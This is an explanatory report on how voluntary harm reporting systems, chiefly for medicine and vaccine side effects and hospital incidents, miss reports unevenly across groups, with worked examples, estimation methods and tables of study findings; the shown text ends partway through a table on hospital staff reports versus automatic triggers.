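# Who goes uncounted in voluntary harm reporting systems: medicines, hospitals, fraud, crime and AI

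## How a harm becomes a report, and how missing reports are measured

A voluntary reporting system records a harm only if someone decides to report it. Patients report the side effects of medicines this way, hospital staff report mistakes in care, and consumers report fraud. Police forces and city repair departments also depend largely on calls from the public. People who work in drug safety call voluntary reporting "spontaneous reporting". No such system captures every harm, and the share of harms that never reach it is usually called under-reporting. Some groups report less often than others for the same harm, so report counts can give a false picture of who suffers harm and from what. Databases of AI incidents, which collect events where an AI system caused or contributed to harm, now have the same problem.

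One of the best-known examples is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes reports from anyone, including doctors, patients and relatives, and requires no proof that the vaccine caused the event. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) manage it together. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, their staff use the reports to spot new, unusual or rare events, follow up clusters and work out which patients are at higher risk. Regulators use the term "signal" for a pattern of reports strong enough to make them investigate. Before it began merging its seven databases in March 2026, FDA processed about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products.

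Regulators rely on these reports partly because they cover many people cheaply. A clinical trial with a few thousand patients will almost certainly miss a side effect that strikes one person in 50,000. Trials also tend to exclude frail people, such as patients with several illnesses, who later take the drug once it is approved. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors and Immune-Related Adverse Drug Reactions*, an analysis of Italian reports on a class of cancer drugs, gives both points as reasons to value voluntary reporting despite its gaps.

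Aviation's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System dates from 1976. NASA runs it and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report situations they thought unsafe. The FAA recommends using the reports to find hazards but advises against using them to determine trends or distributions. One report of a confusing runway sign is enough reason to inspect the sign. To learn whether such confusion is growing, or which pilots it affects most, investigators would need to know what share of confused pilots reported it.

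### The steps between a harm and a record

After a harm happens, someone has to notice it, link it to a cause, know where to report it, and be able and willing to do so. The system then has to accept the report. Anyone who drops out at one step is missing from all the later ones.

The early steps are the hardest to observe. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from injury to legal dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Their main example was asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years, so they did not see it as an injury. They named the injury when they began to see their breathlessness as a problem, blamed when they held the employer or the manufacturer responsible, and claimed when they asked for a remedy. Felstiner and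 his co-authors argued that most injuries that never become disputes drop out early, before any institution is involved, and that both social position and personality affect who reaches the later steps.

Even professionals can be unsure where to report. The FAA lists lack of awareness among the reasons aviation workers under-report. Reporting also takes time, a language the system accepts and often an internet connection. In health care, money and legal status matter too, since people who cannot register with a doctor will not appear in a doctor's records.

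Willingness to report depends on trust, fear, shame and whether the person expects any good to come of it. The FAA tries to reduce the fear by granting limited immunity from enforcement to people who report an incident within ten days. It acknowledges that some people may report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule, though it thinks this is becoming less common. Severity also affects reporting. VAERS receives few reports of sore arms, even though they follow a great many injections, and people are more likely to report serious and unexpected events, according to its user guide. Reporting therefore varies between kinds of harm as well as between groups of people.

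A proxy reporter is anyone who reports on behalf of the person harmed, such as a nurse, a company, a journalist or a community group. With a proxy reporter, the person harmed can skip some of these steps. For example, a patient does not need to know that the system exists if a nurse files the report.

Epidemiologists have estimated the losses in chains of this kind. FoodNet, a network of state and federal health agencies, tracks infections that people catch from food. CDC's *About FoodNet* describes the chain from exposure to report as a pyramid. Some people who encounter a germ fall ill, some of them see a doctor, and some of those give a sample. A laboratory tests some of the samples for the right germ and finds it in some of those, and then someone has to report the result to a health department. FoodNet staff survey laboratories, doctors and the public to estimate the loss at each step,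 and use those losses to estimate how many people fell ill.

The share of infections that get reported is calculated by multiplying the shares that pass each stage. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with an infection that causes symptoms in 90% of cases. If 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and doctors and laboratories report 55% of those, then about 30 infections in every 100 reach the authorities, and each report stands for about 3.4 infections. The paper uses separate terms for people who never seek care and for cases that reach a clinic but go no further. The two need different remedies, since better forms for doctors don't help count people who stay at home.

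*Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* (Desta, Ota and colleagues, 2023) uses real data to estimate a longer chain for infections in the spring of 2020. It estimated that 83% of infected people had symptoms. Of those, 43% met the official criteria for a test, and 37% of that group sought care. About 70% of the people who sought care got a test, the test detected 79% of true infections, and 80% of positive results reached the city's health department. Each step kept more than a third of the remaining infections, but together they left about 6 in 100 on record. The full simulation, which allowed for uncertainty at each step, gave 18 infections for every reported case, with a range of 12 to 29.

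That range probably understates the uncertainty. In the researchers' own survey of residents, only about a fifth of the people who sought care got a test. They thought this was too low, so they used it as the minimum and took 75%, a figure from research on the H1N1 flu pandemic, as the most likely value. Using the survey's figure instead would have made the multiplier three to four times as large.

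### Why a count cannot settle the question

The steps reduce to one identity:

reports = people exposed × harm rate × reporting rate

Exposure is how many people used the product or were subject to the system, and how much. The harm rate is the share of them who suffered the harm. The reporting rate is the number of reports divided by the number of harms, and it equals the chances of a harm getting through each step to become a report, multiplied together. The identity assumes that every report describes a real harm that the product or system caused, which is often untrue.

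A count of reports means little without knowing how many people took the drug, because a widely used drug can collect more reports than a rarely used one even if it is safer. The FDA warns users of its database that they cannot use the reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. *Pituitary-Related Adverse Events and Onset Patterns Caused by Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, a study of Japanese reports on cancer drugs, leaves out the number of reports for each type of cancer because readers could mistake the cancer with the most reports for the one with the highest risk.

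Dividing reports by the number of people exposed gives the harm rate multiplied by the reporting rate, and an analyst who knows only the product cannot recover the two factors. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) proved a version of this for city residents who report problems such as fallen trees. Suppose incidents occur at a rate Λ, people report an open incident at a rate λ, and each incident stays open for a time T. The city then records incidents at the rate Λ(1 − e^(−λT)), and many pairs of Λ and λ give the same recorded rate. A district with 100 fallen trees a year and a one-in-two chance of a report for each tree produces 50 records, as does a district with 200 fallen trees and a one-in-four chance. They note that several earlier studies compared neighborhoods by their counts alone, and so had to assume that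 the real number of problems was the same everywhere.

An invented example shows how misleading a count of reports can be. Suppose a phone company overcharges some of its customers, and a consumer agency collects complaints. Groups A and B each include 10,000 of the company's customers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 2% | 4% |
| Customers overcharged | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of noticing | 0.8 (160 left) | 0.6 (240 left) |
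| Chance of knowing where to complain | 0.5 (80 left) | 0.25 (60 left) |
| Chance of being willing | 0.25 (20 left) | 0.2 (12 left) |
| Reports | 20 | 12 |
| Reporting rate | 10% | 3% |

Group B suffers twice the harm and files 40% fewer complaints, so an agency that sent its investigators where the complaints came from would send them to Group A. People in Group B are only a little less likely than those in Group A to notice a harm and a little less willing to complain, but the gap in knowing where to go is larger. Because these differences multiply, Group B's reporting rate is less than a third of Group A's.

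The example also shows how reports can rise while harm stays the same. If the agency advertises its complaint line until half of Group B knows about it, Group B's complaints double to 24. FDA lists publicity and a product's time on the market among the things that influence reporting. If the advertising instead reaches everyone in Group A and no one in Group B, the complaints stand at 40 to 12 and reflect the harm less accurately than before. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that reforms such as small claims courts and waived court fees have a similar effect, because they help people who already have a dispute and may widen the gap between them and people whose harm never became a dispute.

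### Equal and unequal under-reporting

Under-reporting is equal when every group has the same reporting rate. If 10% of overcharged customers complained in both groups, the agency would receive 20 complaints from Group A and 40 from Group B. The total would be a tenth of the true number, but the agency would still see that Group B had twice as many overcharged customers, and it could correct the total by multiplying by ten.

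Under-reporting does more damage when some groups report at lower rates than others, because no single multiplier can correct it. In the example, customers filed 32 complaints about 600 overcharges. If the agency learned the true total and scaled every complaint up to match, it would credit Group A with 375 overcharges and Group B with 225. The total would be right, but Group B actually had more overcharges than Group A. This is why Gibbons and her co-authors recommend multipliers specific to the disease, country, age group and sex.

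When two groups under-report harm equally, their reports give an accurate comparison of risk only if false reports are rare. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias* gives the formula for medical databases, and the same algebra applies to reports. If R is the true risk, s the chance that a real case is recorded and f the chance that an unharmed person is recorded by mistake, the apparent risk is R × s + (1 − R) × f. For example, if two groups of 10,000 people have harm rates of 2% and 4%, 10% of real cases are reported in both, and one unharmed person in a thousand complains by mistake, the groups file about 30 and 50 complaints. The true ratio of 2 then appears as about 1.7.

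Analysts can still draw conclusions if they assume a limit on how unequal the reporting is. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) defines a report-to-incidence ratio, which is the chance that a member of a group files a report divided by the chance that the member suffers the harm. If a group's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the people exposed, and its ratio is at most b times the average, then its risk is at least β/b times the average risk. For example, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports and a ratio no more than 1.25 times the average must have at least 1.4 times the average risk. In tests on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups that other evidence had already shown to fare worse, and it needed only a fraction of the data.

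The weak point is b, which cannot be calculated from the reports. In the phone company example, Group A makes up half the customers and files 62.5% of the complaints, so β is 1.25. An analyst who also set b at 1.25 would conclude that Group A's risk was at least average, when it is two-thirds of the average. Group A's true b is almost 1.9. The test would not flag Group B, because it flags only groups that file more than their share of reports. The method suits cases where the people harmed most complain at close to the usual rate.

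*Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021) describes another way to compare groups, which works even when nobody can estimate the total number of cases. The method estimates how much more common an under-reported condition is in one group than in another. It assumes that patients with the same recorded features are equally likely to have the condition, whichever group they belong to. That assumption seems doubtful where doctors record one group's symptoms less fully, but the method can still give a lower bound on the disparity when the assumption fails in some ways.

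Exposure figures can also leave people out. Gibbons and her co-authors note that a census may miss migrants and other marginalized people, who are then missing from both the population figure and the case count. A low official rate may therefore describe only the people whom officials counted.

### Ways to measure the missing reports

Most ways of estimating the reporting rate use an independent record, meaning evidence of harm that does not depend on anyone choosing to report.

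- Close monitoring: researchers follow a defined set of people, such as patients in a hospital ward, record every harm themselves and check how many reached the reporting system.
- A list of known victims: a company's customer records may show who lost money to a fraud, and investigators can count how many of those people complained.
- A survey: a victimization survey asks a sample of the population whether they suffered a harm and whether they reported it.
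- Automatic detection: software searches medical records for traces of harm, such as a dose of an antidote.
- Repeat reports: Liu and colleagues use second and third reports of the same fallen tree to estimate how quickly people report a tree once it is down, with no outside record at all.
- Overlap between lists: when two separate lists of the same kind of event have few entries in common, many events are probably on neither.

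Each method has blind spots, some of which the reporting system shares. A telephone survey misses people without telephones, and Gibbons and her co-authors note that language barriers and missing registration may also lead surveys to leave out groups that seldom report. Surveys cannot find harms that victims never noticed, and asking people about their symptoms may change what they notice. Records are better for finding such harms. Felstiner and his co-authors suggested reading loan documents to find house buyers with unfair contracts, including those who still thought they had a good deal.

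## Side effects of medicines and vaccines

Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Officials asked doctors and dentists to send in a yellow card whenever they suspected that a medicine had harmed a patient. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now runs the scheme and takes reports online and through an app. Patients have been able to file their own reports since 2005, according to *Adverse drug reaction reporting in the UK*. Drug companies must by law report the reactions they learn of. *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* notes that new medicines and vaccines carry a black triangle on their labels, which means that the MHRA wants reports of every suspected reaction to them.

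In the United States, the main database for medicines was for many years the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA has since merged it with its other databases, but most published research still uses the old name. Patients and professionals can report to the FDA through its MedWatch program or tell the manufacturer, which must then report to the FDA, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not on the label. In *Evaluation of a natural language processing tool for extracting gender, weight, ethnicity, and race*, Dang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at the FDA counted 6.7 million reports from 2016 to 2020. Only about 6% came directly from patients and professionals, and manufacturers sent nearly all the rest. What the FDA learns about a patient therefore usually depends on what the company asked and wrote down.

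VAERS takes vaccine reports from manufacturers as well as the public, and these reports are hard to compare across groups. McCormick (2026), in *Postvaccine Hepatitis Reports More Often Serious in Children vs Adults*, described an analysis in which reports of hepatitis after vaccination were more often serious in children than in adults. Children may fall more seriously ill, or adults may be less likely to report a mild case in a child than in themselves. VAERS does not count the doses given, so the risk cannot be calculated from its reports alone.

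The World Health Organization pools reports from national systems in VigiBase, a database run by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. Patients do not normally report to VigiBase directly, so a harm reaches it only if the patient's own country has a working system and shares its reports.

Regulators treat the reports as a starting point and check them against other evidence (*FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Essentials*, 2025). A few reports can prompt this checking if the reaction is unusual enough. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 cases from VAERS of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another, among infants who had received RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus. The CDC advised doctors to postpone further doses, researchers compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones and found that the risk was real,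 and the vaccine left the market. The physician Jake Scott recounts these events in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries* (2026), an opinion article for CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

### How many reactions go unreported

Researchers mostly estimate how many reactions never reach a regulator by monitoring patients closely. If they find 200 reactions on a hospital ward and the national database contains 12 of them, the under-reporting rate is 94%.

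*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) found a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies from 12 countries. The middle half of the studies fell between 82% and 98%. Rates in hospitals and general practices did not differ significantly overall, but the results for serious reactions were mixed. The last column of the table gives the number of reactions that each report stands for, which is 100 divided by the percentage of reactions reported.

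| What the studies counted | Median under-reporting | Reactions per report |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 studies | 94% | 17 |
| General practice, all reactions (5 studies) | 95% | 20 |
| General practice, more serious reactions (5 studies) | 80% | 5 |
| Hospitals, more serious reactions (5 studies) | 95% | 20 |
| Particular serious reactions to particular drugs (19 studies) | 85% | 7 |

General practitioners seem to have reported serious reactions at about four times the rate of reactions overall. Hospital staff apparently missed as large a share of serious reactions as of all reactions, although that finding rests on only five studies.

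The studies disagree more than the percentages make it seem. At 82% under-reporting, there is one report for every five or six reactions, and at 98% there is one for every 50. Multiplying the number of reports by 17 to get the "true" number means choosing one point in that ninefold range.

The result also depends on how hard the researchers looked. Close monitoring finds many mild and familiar reactions, such as nausea from an antibiotic, and a regulator has little need for more reports of these. The 85% figure for particular serious reactions is still high, and it is probably a better guide to what regulators miss.

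Later figures are similar. García-Abeijon and colleagues, whose review of professionals' reasons appears below, put the share of reactions reported at 6% to 10%, and a 2017 review of patients' reasons put it at 5% to 10%. Both figures come from earlier research, so their agreement adds little evidence.

*Yellow Card*, a notice the MHRA wrote after reports fell in 2018, estimates that 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of others are reported. The agency later said these figures should not be used for COVID-19 vaccines, because public awareness of the reporting scheme was so high during the vaccination campaign. A reporting rate for one product may therefore be badly wrong for another, or for the same product a few years later.

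Hazell and Shakir set out to compare kinds of reaction. Their 94% figure is for patients as a whole, and the rate could differ widely between groups of patients.

### Why professionals and patients do not report

In 1976 the British physician Inman listed reasons why doctors fail to report side effects, which drug safety researchers call the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, used an extended version of the list to sort 65 studies from 36 countries. Ignorance came up in 86% of the studies. This category covers failing to recognize a reaction, not knowing how or where to report it, and thinking that only serious reactions need reporting. Lethargy, which covers lack of time, forgetfulness and procrastination, came up in 85%.

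These percentages are shares of studies, so they show how often a reason came up but little about how many people it stops from reporting. The review also gives the average share of respondents who cited each reason in the studies that mentioned it.

| Reason | Studies that mention it | Average share of respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 86% | 38% |
| Lethargy | 85% | 33% |
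| Belief that drugs on the market are already known to be safe | 46% | 29% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| No form to hand | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |
| Wanting payment | 22% | 22% |

A missing form looks like a minor problem in the first column but about as serious as ignorance in the second, and it is much easier to fix than ignorance. Age, sex and years of experience made little difference to whether professionals reported, and the reasons for not reporting had barely changed since the same group's previous review in 2009.

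Response rates in the surveys ranged from 16% to 100%, and none of the 65 papers described the people who did not reply. Professionals who ignore a questionnaire about reporting may well be the same ones who ignore the reporting form, in which case the surveys understate lethargy.

Many patients do not know that they can report a side effect, or see no reason to. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 studies, most of them from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia. In the seven studies that measured awareness, about 75% of participants (range 44% to 94%) did not know that they could report a reaction. Others knew of a system but thought that reporting was the doctor's job, or stopped the drug, expected to recover and saw no point in telling anyone. In one UK study, people who had reported complained that the paper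 form was long and only in English, the telephone line opened only in working hours and the website sometimes lost what they had typed.

Some patients in Uganda and Nepal also did not report because they could not afford to post the form, and some in Uganda feared that their health workers would disapprove. Patients who did report mostly wanted to spare others the same experience, and some reported because they thought their doctor had not taken them seriously or would not file an accurate report.

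### What raises reporting

García-Abeijon and colleagues cite several studies in which lectures and workshops increased reporting, but the increase faded, so they recommend repeating the sessions. They also suggest trying "nudges", small changes such as reminders that make a desired action more likely, though the evidence for these comes from other parts of medicine.

Li, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) estimated the effect of such measures in *Effectiveness of interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting by healthcare professionals*. Only 13 of 10,021 search results qualified, and most of those studies were of low quality. Electronic reporting tools increased reports almost 14-fold on average, and traditional education about 4-fold. But the 95% confidence intervals ran from −5 to 33 for the electronic tools and from 0.7 to 8 for education. Both intervals include 1, which would mean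 no change. A negative multiple is impossible, so the first interval mainly shows that the studies were few and disagreed widely.

A rough calculation suggests that the averages do not apply to whole countries. If 6% of reactions reached a regulator, a 14-fold increase would bring the share above 80%. The clinics in these studies probably started with almost no reports, so a few more produced a large multiple.

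*Making medicines safer*, an analysis of Yellow Cards submitted by patients in the UK, describes a dramatic increase in patient reporting compared with 2005 to 2007, particularly about vaccines. More of the later reports concerned a single drug and a serious reaction, which may make them easier to use. A small study that compared reports of the same incident found doctors' fear that patients would leave out clinical details to be unfounded. But in *Multidimensional Assessment of Neurological Adverse Reactions Related to PD‐1 Inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs in the US database FAERS, professionals provided more complete information than consumers did.

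On October 8, 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced a plan that would pay doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). The plan would also let people file VAERS reports from a phone and require electronic health records to capture suspected injuries. Scott, in the article for CIDRAP, welcomes easier forms and agrees that VAERS captures only a fraction of events. But he objects that the payments would reward doctors for attributing an illness to a vaccine without any check on whether they were right, so recorded injuries would rise even if real ones did not.

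Payment would address only some of the reasons in the table above. In the studies that mentioned money, about a fifth of professionals cited it as a reason. Payment also would not help patients who have no doctor. Training and electronic tools have the same limit. They add reports about patients whom clinics already see, so they could widen the gap between groups.

### Who is missing from the reports

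The best US evidence on unequal reporting comes from a 2024 study by Muñoz and colleagues, which the FDA's *Sociodemographic Characteristics of Adverse Event Reporting* summarizes. The researchers counted the reports that consumers in each county sent directly to the FDA from 2011 to 2015 and divided by the county's population. The lowest quarter of counties had fewer than 5.5 reports per 100,000 residents over the five years, and the highest quarter had more than 17.6. The researchers found no reports from about a fifth of the 3,136 counties, according to the consumer health newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*.

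They then considered many county characteristics together, including prescriptions per resident. Counties reported less if they had more rural residents, more American Indian or Alaska Native residents, more children or more people with limited English proficiency. For this last group, the study counted people over five who said they spoke English less than "well". The official US definition is broader, covering people who do not speak English as their primary language and have limited ability to read, speak, write or understand it. Counties with higher incomes, more women, more people over 65 and more mental health providers reported more. Worst Pills, Best Pills adds that counties with a higher share of African American residents reported less. The FDA's summary mentions that pattern only for counties with at least 20,000 people.

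Texas counties along the Mexican border were often among the lowest for reporting. They also had the state's highest shares of Hispanic residents and of people in fair or poor health, and its lowest English proficiency. Good health can hardly explain the low reporting, but people who are ill and cannot afford medicines would have fewer side effects to report, so part of the gap may be due to less treatment. The national analysis provides some evidence against this, since prescriptions per resident had no association with reporting once the other factors were in the model.

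The study gives good reason to suspect that people with limited English under-report more than others, but it does not measure by how much. It compared counties, and a county with many Spanish speakers may report little because its English speakers also report little. The researchers had no independent record of harm, so what the FDA calls a reporting rate is only the number of reports per resident. The analysis also excludes people who told their doctor or the manufacturer instead of the FDA. The FDA now offers a reporting form in Spanish, but this does not help people who read neither English nor Spanish.

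New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, published counts of reported reactions to COVID-19 vaccines by ethnicity. Up to December 4, 2021, Medsafe (2021) had received 3,559 reports for Māori, 1,254 for Pacific peoples, 4,312 for Asian people and 31,627 for people of European or other ethnicity. By the end of February 2022, Medsafe (2022) listed 5,164 reports for Māori after the Pfizer vaccine, Comirnaty, and 44,550 for people of European or other ethnicity. The tables do not include how many doses each group received, so the counts cannot be compared directly.

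There is little evidence on poverty and country income. The county study used household income, and the only direct evidence from poorer countries in Al Dweik's review is a few small interview studies. Two of García-Abeijon's 65 studies took place before there was a drug safety system to report to. Most reporters in *Disproportionality analysis of quinolone safety in children*, a study of antibiotics that used FAERS, were in the United States, Europe and South America, and the researchers doubted whether their findings would hold for other populations. None of this work compares the share of reactions that were reported in a deprived group with the share in a wealthier one. The close monitoring behind the 94% figure would allow that comparison if researchers recorded who the patients were.

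### How a signal disappears

Regulators rarely know how many people take a drug, so they look for signals by checking whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about that drug than of the reports about all other drugs. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which analysts calculate from four counts of reports.

| | The reaction | All other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a | b |
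| All other drugs | c | d |

reporting odds ratio = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = ad / bc

A ratio of 1 means that the reaction makes up the same share of reports about this drug as of reports about other drugs. Analysts usually add a 95% confidence interval, which is e^(ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)). One common rule is to flag a signal when there are at least three reports of the reaction and the whole interval lies above 1. The ratio does not measure the risk of a reaction, because it only compares reports with other reports.

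Under-reporting can cancel out of this calculation. If everyone in a group reported a tenth as often for every drug and reaction, all four counts would fall to a tenth and the ratio would stay the same. But if two groups that report at different rates are pooled, under-reporting can distort the ratio.

Suppose a hypothetical drug causes extra skin reactions in Group B but no more than the usual number in Group A. Group B files far fewer reports than Group A.

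| | Drug, skin reactions | Drug, other reports | Other drugs, skin reactions | Other drugs, other reports | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9 | 891 | 900 | 89,100 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.9 |
| Group B | 4 | 96 | 100 | 9,900 | 4.1 | 1.5 to 11.4 |
| Both groups | 13 | 987 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1.3 | 0.8 to 2.3 |
| Both, if B filed ten times as many | 49 | 1,851 | 1,900 | 188,100 | 2.6 | 2.0 to 3.5 |

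Group B's ratio is 4.1 and its interval lies above 1, so an analyst who looked at B alone would see a signal. In the pooled data, B supplies only a tenth of the reports on the drug, so the ratio falls to 1.3 and the signal disappears. If B had filed ten times as many reports in the same proportions, the pooled ratio would be 2.6 and the analyst would have investigated, even though the harm to B would be the same.

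Standard adjustment for group does not solve this. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a common way to average a ratio across groups, also gives 1.3 here because it weights each group by how many reports it supplies. The analyst has to calculate B's ratio separately, which is possible only if the reports record who belongs to B.

Recording the group on a few reports is not enough either. Suppose a random quarter of B's reports named the group. The analyst would have 1 skin reaction and 24 other reports for the drug, against 25 and 2,475 for other drugs. The ratio would still be 4.1, but the interval would run from 0.5 to 32, and the single skin reaction report would not meet the minimum of three.

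The actual risk of some reactions differs by ancestry. ACE inhibitors, a common treatment for high blood pressure, can cause angioedema, a swelling under the skin that can block the airway when it affects the tongue or throat. Dang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Black patients have a higher risk of angioedema than other patients, and that Chinese patients are more prone to the cough these drugs cause. Genes explain some of these differences. A study from Queen Mary University of London found that 9% of the reactions in Yellow Card reports involved medicines whose risk depends partly on the patient's genes, and that three genes accounted for 75% of those, according to BIVDA's *Study shows 9% of all MHRA Yellow Card adverse drug reaction reports* (2025). A genetic test result would be more useful to a regulator than an ethnic category, but reports seldom have room for one, and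 most patients can at least state their ethnicity.

### Blank fields

In practice the FDA could almost never have run the separate analysis. Race and ethnicity, which US forms record separately, were each missing from 98.6% of the reports that Dang and colleagues counted for 2016 to 2020. The blanks came overwhelmingly from manufacturers. Of about 6.3 million manufacturer reports, 72 recorded the patient's race, compared with about 24% of the reports that patients and professionals sent directly to the FDA.

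The design of the system explains much of the difference. MedWatch forms had no separate field for race or ethnicity before 2016. By then, manufacturers had to report through an electronic system, required since June 2015, that still had no such field when Dang and colleagues wrote in 2022.

The FDA team tried to recover the missing information with a program that searched the free-text description in each report for words indicating the patient's gender, weight, ethnicity or race. It worked well for gender, reducing the number of blanks by a third. It reduced the blanks for ethnicity and race by less than 4% because reporters had seldom written that information down. In the test sample, the program found every mention of ethnicity and 85% of mentions of race. The team concluded that any further improvement would have to come from the people who file reports.

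British reports are slightly more complete than US ones. *Communicating dermatologic drug safety* (Burstein and Maibach, 2026) compares US and UK reports on dapsone, a drug for leprosy and several skin diseases. Ethnicity was unknown for 76% of the 497 Yellow Cards that came directly from patients and professionals. Those 497 seem to include cards from before 2010, when MHRA began routinely asking about ethnicity, so the share of recent cards with ethnicity missing is probably lower. Only five reports concerned patients who identified as Black or Black British African. The FDA's public dashboard showed no ethnicity data for dapsone.

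MHRA deliberately leaves the ethnicity question optional. In a 2024 answer to a request for reports on clozapine, an antipsychotic, it explained that it avoids making every field compulsory in order to get as many reports as possible. The table in that answer listed 14 reports for African patients. The policy is sensible if a longer form would drive people away, and the evidence on lethargy suggests that it would, but it also leaves MHRA with reports it cannot sort by ethnicity.

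Ethnicity was unknown for only 742 of the roughly 41,500 vaccine reports that Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator, had received by December 2021, or less than 2%. A health service that already records patients' ethnicity could add it to a report without asking the reporter for it.

Blank fields usually follow a pattern. At a 2023 workshop on race and ethnicity data organized by the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2023), a nonprofit that supports the FDA, Michele Jonsson Funk of the University of North Carolina pointed out that such data are often not missing at random. Researchers studying the PD-1 cancer drugs found that weight was missing from 70% of their FAERS reports and age from 25%, and that the gaps depended on who reported and from which country. They decided not to fill the gaps by statistical estimation because it assumes that the blanks are random.

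Discarding incomplete reports can also bias the results. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event reporting with aspirin, statins, and their co-exposure*, a study of FAERS data up to 2025, found that age was missing from 42% of reports. Keeping only complete reports removed almost half the data, and only 21 of the 31 signals held up. If one group leaves fields blank more often than another, discarding incomplete reports removes a larger share of its reports.

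## Hospital safety reports written by staff

Almost all hospital safety reports come from proxy reporters, like the manufacturers that send most drug reports to the FDA and the AI companies that pass users' complaints to regulators. When a patient falls out of bed or receives the wrong dose, a staff member fills in an online form, choosing a category and describing what happened. Staff can also report near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Managers use the reports to decide what to investigate and change.

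Patients often cannot file a report themselves. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the report*, studied a maternity unit in a UK teaching hospital that had switched reporting systems, and patients could not use either the old one or the new one. For harm with no visible sign to be reported, the patient has to make a staff member understand it, and the staff member has to decide that it deserves a report.

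### How much staff leave out

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured how many harms hospitals miss. Its report *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of the patients reviewed had suffered harm. These patients were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, and had left hospital in October 2018. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether each harm appeared in their incident reports or other surveillance systems.

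The hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They had captured about a third of the events and had no record of 49%, while the answer was unclear for the other 16%. Staff considered 46% of the missed events part of normal care, such as known complications and side effects, rather than harm, TechTarget reports.

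An earlier HHS OIG study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, found that these systems missed 86% of harms. It counted a harm as captured only if it appeared in an incident report, while the 2025 figure also includes harms that hospitals found through other surveillance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the broader count.

### Comparing staff reports with automatic triggers

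Medical records can reveal harm independently of staff reports. In a chart review, a clinician reads the record for signs that care went wrong. Software can also check the record using rules called automatic triggers, such as one that flags any patient who receives naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose. Others flag blood sugar below 50 in a patient on insulin, or a gut infection after antibiotics. Triggers catch only harms that show up in laboratory or pharmacy data, so they may miss a misunderstood consent form or a delayed diagnosis.

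*Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations* (Schulson, Novack and colleagues, 2021) compared triggers with staff reports for 141,877 adult admissions to one US academic hospital from October 2014 to December 2018. Staff reported at least one event in 10.6% of admissions, and triggers flagged at least one in 4.6%. A research nurse checked 237 intensive care admissions by hand and found that 93% of the triggers' flags were real harms.

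The rate ratios in the table come from Schulson's supplementary tables and are adjusted for age, diagnosis, severity of illness, length of stay and other factors. A ratio of 0.90 means 10% fewer events than in the comparison group, which is White patients for the first three rows and English speakers for the rest. The last column divides the staff ratio by the trigger ratio. If triggers measured all harm, the result would be the group's reporting rate relative to the comparison group's.

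| Group | Staff reports (95% interval) | Triggers (95% interval) | Staff ÷ triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.96 (0.91 to 1.01) | 1.11 (1.03 to 1.20) | 0.86 |
| Latino patients | 0.90 (0.83 to 0.98) | 1.06 (0.93 to 1.20) | 0.85 |
| Asian patients | 0.87 (0.80 to 0.96) | 0.95 (0.83 to 1.09) | 0.92 |
| All patients with limited English | 0.89 (0.85 to 0.94) | 0.97 (0.89 to 1.05) | 0.92 |
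| Spanish speakers | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.99) | 1.10 (0.96 to 1.25) | 0.82 |
| Chinese speakers | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) | 0.81 (0.65 to 1.00) | 1.05 |
| Russian speakers | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.14) | 1.12 |

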